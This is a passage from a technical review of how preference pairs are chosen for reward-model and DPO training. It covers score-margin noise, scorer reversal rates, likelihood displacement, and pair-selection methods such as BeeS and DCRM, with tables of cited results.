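judgements. At δ = 0.05, which corresponds to a true gap of 0.2, this is 1,051 judgements. A true gap of 3 needs about 13. Smaller panels help little with near ties: if 55% of people prefer the better response, the majority of three annotators is right 57% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 84% of the time.

Lee's data are comparisons between *models* across many prompts, not between two responses. Of 34 model pairs from Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive judgements, six were within 10 percentage points of an even split, and the median pair among those six needed 506 judgements. Three of 15 pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, were that close, and their median was 1,878 judgements. Both groups are small, but the formula depends only on *p*, so it applies equally to two responses.

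It also assumes that the judgements are independent. At δ = 0.05, Lee calculates that a correlation of just 0.001 between judgements raises the number of judgements needed above 10,000. Repeated comparisons of the same two responses by one LLM judge are likely to be much more strongly correlated than that, so repeating them mostly gives a more precise measure of that judge's preference.

A reward model can learn from many near-tied pairs with one label each, provided that the pairs share features and the labels are not systematically biased. The developer doesn't need to determine which response is better in any single pair. Under the Fisher information formula, a second label on a pair provides as much information about the reward weights as a first label on another pair with the same feature difference.

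### How often a scorer reverses the order

Suppose a scorer gives each response its true reward plus an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. For a true gap *g*, the scorer ranks the two responses in the wrong order with probability Φ(−*g*/0.71), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

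| True gap | Share of people who prefer the worse response | Chance that the scorer reverses the order | Average reward lost by following the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 39% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 24% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 27% | 8% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.2% | 0.005 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.001% | almost 0 |

The last column shows the gap multiplied by the chance of a reversal. This product peaks at a gap of about 0.5, because reversals are more common in closer pairs but each one does less harm. Counting wrong labels therefore exaggerates the harm that near-tied pairs do to the choice between responses.

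The table puts scores and rewards on the same scale, but real scorers may not. Tsai and colleagues, for example, treat a large gap between rubric scores as only a proxy for a large gap in reward.

Researchers who simulate label errors distribute them across pairs in different ways. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the simulated annotator gives the correct label with probability σ(β × reward gap), so pairs with similar rewards get more wrong labels. The labels are random at β = 0 and approach perfect accuracy as β grows. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also allows the chance of a label flip to vary by pair.

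Other experiments flip a set share of the labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares models trained on partly flipped labels with a DPO model trained on clean ones, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. Ordinary DPO's win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. If labels are flipped regardless of the score gap, the flips reverse many clear preferences and probably do more damage than the same number of errors among near ties.

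Averaging repeated scores reduces independent errors, but slowly. Averaging 25 scores per response lowers the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1 and the chance of reversing a gap of 0.2 from 39% to 8%.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested scoring each response five times, on 500 prompts with four responses each. The share of prompts with a tie for the top score dropped from 99% to 29%, but the judge's accuracy at finding the best response rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In a simulation on the same data, rescoring only the top two responses when their scores were close gave 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

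Averaging also does not remove errors tied to a feature of the response, such as a judge giving every long answer half a point too much.

### Certain labels for uncertain preferences

A label made by comparing two scores differs from a person's choice, even when the scores are accurate. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) assumes that binary labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. It also describes AI feedback that gives a probability, such as a 70% chance that the first response is better. If a developer picks whichever response has a probability above 50%, the first response wins every such pair, whereas people would choose it in about 70 out of 100. Soft labels avoid this problem by keeping the 70%.

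The next table shows what a model would learn from 100 pairs with the same true gap if it could fit that group's gap freely. The noisy scorer makes the same errors as before.

| Source of the labels | Labels for the better response, gap 0.2 | Learned gap | Labels for the better response, gap 2 | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 55% | 0.2 | 88% | 2 |
| Noisy scorer, higher score wins | 61% | 0.45 | 99.8% | 6.1 |
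| Errorless scorer, higher score wins | 100% | no limit | 100% | no limit |

The errorless scorer gives the same labels for a gap of 0.2 as for a gap of 2. Training on those labels would widen both gaps without limit, but regularisation, early stopping and the need to fit other pairs keep the learned gaps finite. Training on the noisy scorer's labels also exaggerates both gaps, but less, because occasional reversed labels show that the preference is not certain.

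How a developer picks the winner can exaggerate the score gap further. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) proves that when pairs come from choosing the best of *N* responses, the gap a reward model learns between two given responses grows linearly with *N*. Suppose the chosen response is the best of *N* samples and the rejected one is a separate random sample. For the same two responses, at the 80th and 60th percentiles of quality, the learned gap is (*N* − 1) × ln(0.8/0.6), which is about 0.9 for *N* = 4 and 4.3 for *N* = 16.

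### What coarse scales do to small gaps

*TrustJudge* (2025) explains how a judge's scores lose information. A judge assigns a probability to each point on its scale, but the usual procedure reports only the most probable point. Suppose the judge gives two responses a 60% chance of a 4 each, and puts the remaining 40% on a 5 for the first and on a 3 for the second. Both receive a 4, although their probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* recommends using the average, which keeps this difference.

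Rounding also widens the range of true gaps behind the smallest non-zero margin. If a rater makes no errors but rounds each score to the nearest half point, a true difference of 0.2 produces a tie about 60% of the time and a half-point margin about 40% of the time. A true difference of 0.9 produces a half-point margin about a fifth of the time. Pairs with the smallest non-zero margin in UltraFeedback can therefore differ in true quality by anything from almost nothing to almost a full point, even without rater error.

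Judges often use only part of their scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that scores changed with the random seed and bunched near the top of the scale. On a 10-point scale, chosen responses often scored above 8, and rejected responses scored only slightly lower. The paper also reports that, on a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave a strictly higher score to the response GPT-4 preferred in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. Ties count as failures in this measure, so the judges did not necessarily reverse the order in the remaining pairs.

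A finer scale can reduce ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), most discrete scoring methods produced far fewer ties with 99 levels than with 9, although taking the most probable score did not benefit in the same way. Average scores still provided useful information about pairs whose discrete scores were tied. But extra levels only help if the judge uses them, and in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 left most of its scale unused.

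Much of the problem in that study came from scoring each response separately. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, but when it saw both responses together, it declared a tie only 3.9% of the time. Those joint comparisons were 78.5% accurate on the pairs that the separate scores had tied, with accuracy rising from 66.3% where the reference gap was small to 94.1% where it was large.

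Comparing responses directly did not always lead to a better final choice than scoring them separately. With four responses per prompt, the study measured how much of the possible improvement over random selection each method achieved. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% when it compared every pair. In a pilot with only 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with pairwise comparison.

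Human annotators show a similar advantage for comparisons in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements. The rank correlation between individual annotators and the group consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared two items and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items separately. Individual annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and some annotators used the extreme scores far more than others. A one-point difference from one annotator may therefore mean less than the same difference from another.

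### Do larger gaps bring more agreement?

Most of the direct evidence suggests that a small score gap is a weak guide to which output is better. *ReFigBench* (2026) compares an automated judge with people who rated reconstructions of scientific figures. Where people had a clear preference, the judge agreed with them 46.7% of the time when its scores differed by less than 2 points, 58.2% at 2 to 5 points and 87.0% above 10 points. The 46.7% rate comes from 306 judgements and is consistent with chance, and the researchers treat such small margins as ties. Two human annotators agreed with each other only 59.1% of the time, so human labels would not have settled many of these cases either.

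Accuracy also rose with the score margin in *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on people's conversations with language models. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a training method that estimates the probability that each pair is a tie. This estimate was higher for the 20% of UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest score gaps than for the 20% with the largest.

How strongly people say they prefer a response can be less informative. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, by hiding one annotator's judgement and predicting it from the others. Agreement with the hidden annotator was only 3.65 percentage points higher when the others stated stronger preferences. The test included only items on which all the other annotators favoured the same response, which probably removed many of the near ties where strength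 would matter most.

### Why the largest gaps exaggerate the difference

Small score gaps may be unreliable, but keeping only the largest ones also selects for scoring errors. A response can score high because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, and selecting the highest score favours both. Selecting the lowest score likewise favours responses that the scorer underrated.

Suppose five responses are equally good and the scorer again makes errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest and lowest scores will differ by about 1.2 on average, all of it error. With 16 responses, the average difference is about 1.8. Sampling more responses and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring therefore produces larger margins even when the responses don't differ in quality.

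When responses vary in quality, the observed margin is the true gap plus scoring error. If true quality and the scorer's errors both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the true gap is on average half the observed margin. At an observed margin of 2, the true gap averages 1 and the order is wrong only about 2% of the time. At an observed margin of 0.2, the true gap averages 0.1 and the order is wrong 42% of the time.

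Rare, severe errors are more dangerous. Suppose a judge mistakenly gives the lowest score to 2% of responses, perhaps because of a formatting problem. A random pair contains one of these responses about 4% of the time. With five responses per prompt, 9.6% of prompts contain at least one, and if the best-scoring response is paired with the worst, the rejected response in those prompts will nearly always be a mis-scored one. These pairs will also have some of the largest margins in the dataset. Xiao and colleagues constructed pairs from seven points along the reward distribution, which allows a more direct test of such extremes.

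*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found signs of this problem in judges' choices. Judges made slightly fewer mistakes when the margin was larger, but each mistake on a high-margin prompt often lost more quality, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Some of these high-margin prompts had only mediocre responses, and the judge seemed to choose among them by a superficial cue. Because almost every prompt had a tie for the top score, the study could examine only a few non-zero margins.

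In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared two reward models with similar scores on RewardBench. The pairs with the largest margin for a prompt under one model were often ambiguous under the other model's scores.

Large-margin selection also changes the kind of data a model trains on. When Tsai and colleagues raised their minimum rubric margin from 1 to 5 points, the number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. The share of pairs whose chosen response came from a stronger teacher model rose from about 30% at the two lowest thresholds to 35–38% at the higher ones.

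### How errors shrink the learned weights

Deng and colleagues nevertheless argue for selecting large margins. Their theory, published at NeurIPS 2025, again treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, so the true gap is ω\*·Δφ, where ω\* holds the true weights and Δφ is the difference in features. An outside error ζ changes this gap before the label is drawn, so the probability that the better response wins is

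$$P(\text{better response wins}) = \sigma(\omega^*\!\cdot\Delta\phi + \zeta)$$

Suppose the true gap is 2 and ζ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The probability is then either 95% or 73%, which averages 84%, whereas a gap of 2 without error gives 88%. Fitting a model to the labels alone gives an estimated gap of about 1.7. The estimate is low because σ flattens as the gap grows, so an error that reduces the gap lowers the probability more than an equal error in the other direction raises it. As the errors grow, the labels approach coin flips and the best-fitting weights approach zero.

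Deng and colleagues call this effect parameter shrinkage and argue that selecting pairs with large observed gaps can counteract it. Label flips are rarer among these pairs, and their errors are more likely to have increased the gap than reduced it, which makes the learned weights larger. Deng and colleagues call this growth parameter inflation. It is the same exaggeration that affects the largest gaps, but here it offsets the shrinkage. They do not derive how large the selected margins should be for the two effects to balance. If the model can separate every pair, the weights can grow without limit, so they recommend regularisation or early stopping.

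The theory does not establish that label errors teach the model the wrong order. Errors of ±1 shrink a true gap of 0.2 to about 0.16, a reduction of about a fifth, and they shrink a gap of 2 by a similar proportion. If every weight shrinks by the same proportion, the model's preferences weaken but its decision boundary does not move. Real errors may be less even, especially when labels are limited.

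The derivation also assumes that the errors are small compared with the true gap, average zero, and do not depend on the features. The first assumption is least plausible for near-tied pairs, although shrinkage also occurs there if the errors are symmetric, as in the example. The last assumption fails if, for example, a scorer overrates long responses. The learned weight on length will then be wrong, and selecting large margins may concentrate the error instead of correcting it.

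Finally, the theory treats labels as random draws from a probability. If the higher-scored response is instead always labeled as preferred, a noisy scorer can exaggerate a gap even before pairs are selected by margin, as when it turned a gap of 0.2 into 0.45. Selecting large margins would exaggerate the gap further.

### Choosing pairs by two margins

Deng and colleagues combine an external margin from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with an implicit margin from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained by DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They leave the factor β out of the implicit margin. The two margins were only weakly related. Implicit margins from 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models agreed closely, so a small model can select pairs for a larger one.

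The method, BeeS, converts each margin *m* into an approximate probability that the label is right, then combines the two:

$$p(m) = \frac{\min(\max(m,L),U)-L}{U-L}, \qquad P = \frac{p_{\text{ext}}\,p_{\text{imp}}}{p_{\text{ext}}\,p_{\text{imp}} + (1-p_{\text{ext}})(1-p_{\text{imp}})}$$

The lower limit *L* is −2, and the upper limit *U* depends on the distribution of margins. If *U* were 6, a margin of 4 would give a probability of 0.75 and a margin of 0 would give 0.25. A pair with two margins of 4 would then score 0.9, and one with margins of 4 and 0 would score 0.5. The rule therefore counts a near tie as evidence against a pair and treats the two margins as independent evidence.

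An earlier version of Deng and colleagues' paper compared this strict rule with adding the margins. The strict rule's win rate on summarisation was 83.25%, against 63.75% for addition, but the two differed by at most 2 percentage points on the other tasks.

The main comparison used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 judged the results, and the table shows win rates in per cent.

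| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | Helpful and harmless | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Largest external margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| External margins near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Most negative external margins | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
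| Most negative implicit margins | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Pairs with near-zero margins did worse than random pairs in every case, but large margins were not always better. On TL;DR, pairs with the largest implicit margins did even worse than those with near-zero margins. BeeS was the only selection method that did well on all three datasets.

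These results are weak evidence against small-margin selection as usually defined. After removing outliers, Deng and colleagues drew the near-zero pairs at random from those with margins between −1 and 1. Many of these pairs may have had negative margins, meaning the response labeled as preferred scored lower than the other. Small-margin selection excludes such pairs. The poor results could therefore come from labels that conflict with the scores as well as from small differences in quality.

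Training loss fell quickly on pairs with the most positive and the most negative margins but stayed higher on pairs with near-zero margins. The model thus learned reversed preferences as easily as correct ones. The near-tied pairs could have been harder to fit because their labels were inconsistent or because their responses were difficult to tell apart.

BeeS had a smaller but fairly consistent advantage on larger models. Deng and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on about 10% of UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. With the base model, BeeS reached 19.5%, against 17.3% for the full dataset and 12.3% for random pairs. With the instruction-tuned model, BeeS reached 30.0%, against 28.6% for the full dataset and 22.7% for random pairs. Selecting by implicit margin alone came within 0.4 points of BeeS on both models, so the external margin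 added little here.

They also ran three rounds of DPO, with the model generating new responses each round. Keeping the best 5,000 of 20,000 pairs per round raised the final length-controlled win rate from 29.0% to 32.3% for the base model and from 44.5% to 48.5% for the instruction-tuned one. They did not repeat their training runs or report error bars, so it is unclear how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

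## Similar responses and falling probabilities during DPO training

Even when every label is correct, DPO training often lowers the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. The loss still improves because the rejected response's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement and defines it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even though training has reduced the loss. The best evidence suggests that this happens when the model's internal representations of the two responses are similar, though papers on pair selection often blame near-tied pairs.

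### How the loss can fall with the chosen response

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between how much the two responses' log-probabilities have changed from the reference model. The table shows two possible results of training on one pair, with β = 0.1.

| | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Implicit margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −52 | 0 | 0.69 |
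| Chosen rises | −45 | −67 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Chosen falls | −55 | −77 | 2 | 0.13 |

The last two rows have the same loss, but in the last row the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than before training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that a model can keep lowering the loss by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen one.

When both responses become less probable, other responses must become more probable. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those other responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

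### Why similar responses make it more likely

A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the chosen response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the rejected one is "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Both responses follow the same prompt and begin with the same five words, so the log-probabilities of those words cancel in the loss. If an update makes those five words less likely, that does not change the loss.

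In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues (2024) suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a low edit distance, where a few insertions, deletions and substitutions turn one response into the other. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the implicit margin whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The penalty is the fall in that response's log-probability times β and a weight λ set by the developer. With λ = 5, the penalty in the last row of the table is 0.1 × 5 × 5 = 2.5, which lowers the margin from 2 to −0.5 and raises the loss to 0.97, higher than before training. The penalty doesn't affect the row in which the chosen response becomes more likely.

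Responses can also be similar in the model's internal representations. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and has another vector for each token it could produce next. The more closely a token's vector aligns with the hidden embedding, the more likely the model is to produce that token. When both responses are single tokens, a DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

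Suppose the vectors have one dimension, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1, towards "Yes". If only the hidden embedding changes, the probabilities change as follows.

| Distance moved | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Log-probability of "No" minus that of "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
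| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 2.9 |

"No" first gains probability from "Never" and then loses probability to "Yes", while the gap that DPO trains on widens throughout. In a training run in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's log-probability likewise rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's fell the whole time.

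Razin and colleagues produced this effect in real models. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. The table shows the largest average fall during training.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
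|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, multiple training examples or tokens, or the initial SFT. These runs used one example and one token, and displacement also occurred without SFT.

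### A measure of similarity inside the model

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If *H*<sub>w</sub> is the sum of the hidden embeddings across the chosen response's tokens and *H*<sub>l</sub> is the same sum for the rejected response, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score indicates more similar responses and predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score also depends on length. If every token had the same embedding *h*, and the chosen and rejected responses had *L*<sub>w</sub> and *L*<sub>l</sub> tokens, the score would be *L*<sub>w</sub>(*L*<sub>l</sub> − *L*<sub>w</sub>)‖*h*‖², which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. Real embeddings vary, but the rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs.

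To test the CHES score, the researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by it, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each subset. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in the low-scoring subsets.

Edit distance did not predict displacement in the same test. At nearly every level of edit distance, the chosen responses became more likely on average. Pal and colleagues' explanation may still apply to pairs that differ by only a token or two, but it does not identify the harmful pairs in an ordinary dataset.

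*DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes displacement to similarity in meaning and gives examples from preference data. In one pair, the responses are "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and "Dan got coke out of the cooler". In another, both are "Female." The second pair wastes a place in the dataset but cannot cause displacement under DPO, because the log-probabilities of identical responses cancel, leaving no update.

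Whole-response measures may also not show where in the response the probability falls. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall to outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and reports that a regularisation term aimed at these tokens reduces displacement.

### When displacement does harm

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, but both models refused less often afterward. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

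Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again beyond that.

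Displacement seems to matter less for general helpfulness. Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with plain DPO and with several remedies for displacement, then measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Plain DPO reached 9.4%, DPO-Positive 4.5%, and DPO with an added log-likelihood term on the chosen response 4.3%. Filtering by CHES score gave 8.1% when they kept 90% of the pairs and 6.2% when they kept half. They do not describe tuning these remedies, which may partly explain the low scores, but preventing displacement did not guarantee a better model.

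### Whether small score margins are to blame

Pang and colleagues state that pairs with small external margins often cause displacement, and they suggest that the differences between nearly identical responses make the gradients unstable. They do not report how the log-probabilities of chosen responses changed at different margins, so their experiments do not test the claim about displacement.

In UltraFeedback, however, Pang and colleagues found that pairs with smaller rating margins tended to contain less similar responses, as measured by the distance between them under a separate text-embedding model. They call this counter-intuitive and suspect the embedding model, but it is plausible for a dataset whose responses come from many different models, since two competent models can write equally good answers that have little in common.

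The term "small margin" adds to the confusion because it doesn't always refer to quality ratings. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it for pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model, and they link these pairs to displacement. They argue that the pairs still contain useful information. Their method makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one raises the chosen response's likelihood *and* lowers the rejected one's, a stricter test than the DPO loss applies.

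A theoretical result in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also suggests that a near tie alone is not enough to make the preferred response less likely. In its analysis of a single training step, DPO makes a response more likely if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current model. That implied chance is 50% at the start of training, so a response that truly wins 55% of the time should become slightly more likely. The analysis leaves out any effect that training on one response has on others, and Razin and colleagues attribute the fall in probability to that effect.

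Score margin and similarity can combine in four ways. Three of the examples below come from Pang and colleagues' selection of UltraFeedback pairs. The dosage example and its scores are invented.

| Score margin | Responses | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Similar | Two rewrites of a sentence, identical except for "into the brainstorming session" and "to the brainstorming session" | 8.0 and 8.0 |
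| Small | Different | Asked how it has been, one response explains that an AI has no feelings, and the other replies that it is doing well and returns the question | 7.0 and 7.0 |
| Large | Similar | "Take one tablet every 12 hours" and "Take one tablet every 2 hours" | 9.0 and 1.0 |
| Large | Different | Asked how many chloroplasts hyenas have, one response explains that animals have none, and the other answers around 100 | 10.0 and 2.0 |

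The two small-margin examples are exact ties, but the same contrast can occur at a margin of half a point. The risk of a wrong label is highest in the first two rows. The risk of displacement depends on the model's embeddings and cannot be inferred from the margin. In Razin and colleagues' single-token test, the preferred response "Yes" and the rejected response "No" had opposite meanings, yet the probability of "Yes" fell to 0.03. The pairs of refusals in their safety experiment belong in the first row, which has both risks.

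### DCRM: score margin relative to distance

Huang and Goyal, in *DCRM*, combine the score margin and the distance between responses in one measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here *r*<sub>Δ</sub> is an external margin from the reward model ArmoRM, *e*<sub>Δ</sub> is the edit distance in tokens, and *p*<sub>Δ</sub> is the absolute difference between the responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator represents the differences that the model should learn, and the denominator all differences.

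ArmoRM's margins in these datasets average only a few hundredths, and for such small values σ(*r*<sub>Δ</sub>) − 0.5 is about *r*<sub>Δ</sub>/4. A pair with a margin of 0.04 and a total distance of 399 therefore has a DCRM of about 0.01/400, or 0.000025. A pair with a quarter of that margin, 0.01, and a distance of 49 has twice the DCRM, about 0.0025/50, or 0.00005.

Huang and Goyal first compared three types of dataset, all built on 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

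- **Same source:** one model generates five responses, and the pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.
- **Different sources, scored:** Gemma-2-9B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct each generate one response, and the reward model decides which is better.
- **Different sources, fixed:** the pairs are the same, but the response from Gemma, the stronger model, is always the chosen one.

The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.6% before training. In the first row, the model generated its own responses. GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

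| Dataset type | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | Reward margin | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 22.4% |
| Different sources, scored | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 14.1% |
| Different sources, fixed | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 13.3% |

The comparison between the first two rows is confounded because the same-source pairs are the extremes of five responses, while the others come from one response per model. Across a wider range of datasets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward margin alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. DCRM was only slightly more predictive than the log-probability difference alone. DCRM's correlation with improvement was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench.

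They then used DCRM to select pairs. Their "best-of-*N*²" method keeps the pair with the highest DCRM among all pairings of *N* responses. The next table compares it with choosing the pair with the largest reward margin from the same responses, with *N* = 5. It shows length-controlled win rates in per cent, with the largest-margin result first.

| Source of the responses | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2B |
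|---|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 22.4 → 22.4 | 22.8 → 24.8 | 27.0 → 28.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5 → 17.4 | 19.4 → 21.7 | 23.0 → 26.7 |
| Two different models | 16.2 → 16.8 | 21.7 → 24.5 | 24.4 → 26.1 |

DCRM selection did at least as well in every case. The paper's main comparison for two different models shows larger gains, such as from 20.0% to 24.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B, but the baseline there had only one response from each model.

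The selected pairs were not near ties. When LLaMA-3.2-1B generated its own responses, the method reduced the average log-probability difference from 120 to 64 and the edit distance from 434 to 356, but the reward margin fell only from 0.042 to 0.036. Choosing the pair with the smallest distance and ignoring the margin gave LLaMA-2-7B a win rate of only 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full measure, because removing most of the differences between responses also removed the useful ones.

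DCRM favours similar responses, whereas Razin and colleagues advise developers to choose distinct ones. These recommendations only partly conflict, because edit distance did not predict displacement and DCRM does not use hidden embeddings. Huang and Goyal measured win rates, not the probabilities of chosen responses, so it is unclear whether their method makes displacement more or less common.

### Near ties over short and long distances

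By DCRM's logic, a near tie between two similar responses can be a clean training signal. If two solutions to a maths problem differ only in that one states the units, the score margin may be small, but the model should learn nearly all of the difference. However, the failure of smallest-distance selection suggests that many such pairs contain no useful difference. Even when a pair does contain one, the scorer must still put the two responses in the right order.

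A near tie between very different responses gets a low DCRM, which conflicts with the information argument. In the earlier example, the pair that set accuracy against clarity was far more informative than the almost identical pair, but DCRM would rank the almost identical pair higher. Its numerator contains only the net margin, so it cannot distinguish two important differences that cancel out from many differences that don't matter.

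Which view fits a dataset depends partly on how the paired responses differ. Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs per dataset. Even in the dataset of LLaMA-2's own responses, only 42% of the named differences were in relevant qualities, such as correctness, and favoured the chosen response. The share was 36% in the dataset that always marked Gemma's response as chosen.

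Irrelevant differences also matter more when they consistently accompany the chosen response. If each style is chosen about half the time, its effects largely cancel across many pairs, and the model can still learn from the qualities that decide the close cases. In the fixed-label dataset, Gemma's style was always chosen. After training, LLaMA-2 used more emojis, which made up five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most. In a separate test, Huang and Goyal trained the same model to prefer human solutions to maths problems over its own, and its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2% as it began to produce repetitive, nonsensical calculations. A developer who uses near-tied pairs from two different models should therefore check that each model's responses are chosen about equally often.

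## Experiments that rank pairs by an external score

In most experiments that rank pairs by an external score, training on pairs with wider margins produces better models. Narrow margins lowered the win rate by more than 20 percentage points in one experiment but made no measurable difference in another. Two methods that filter whole prompts instead favour responses with close scores.

### Ranking pairs with a perfect scorer

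Wrong labels are the most obvious reason for near-tied pairs to do badly, so a good test would remove the scorer's mistakes. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, does this by assuming an oracle reward model, which gives every response its true reward. The paper calls pairs with a large reward gap easy and those with a small gap hard. Easier pairs gave better results in reward-model training, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method described below. The advantage was greatest for smaller base models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the post-training compute.

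Their abstract on the ICLR conference site gives no model sizes, pair counts or win rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear. It also doesn't explain how the oracle's rewards are turned into labels. If the response with the higher reward always wins, near-tied pairs are all labelled correctly, and something other than wrong labels must cause their poor results. If the labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities, many near-tied pairs would have labels that favour the worse response.

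The result for small models conflicts with a literal application of Sorscher and colleagues' theory of data pruning, in which hard examples help when there are many examples per parameter. A smaller model has more examples per parameter, so hard examples should help it. Small models may lack the capacity to represent the fine distinctions in near-tied pairs.

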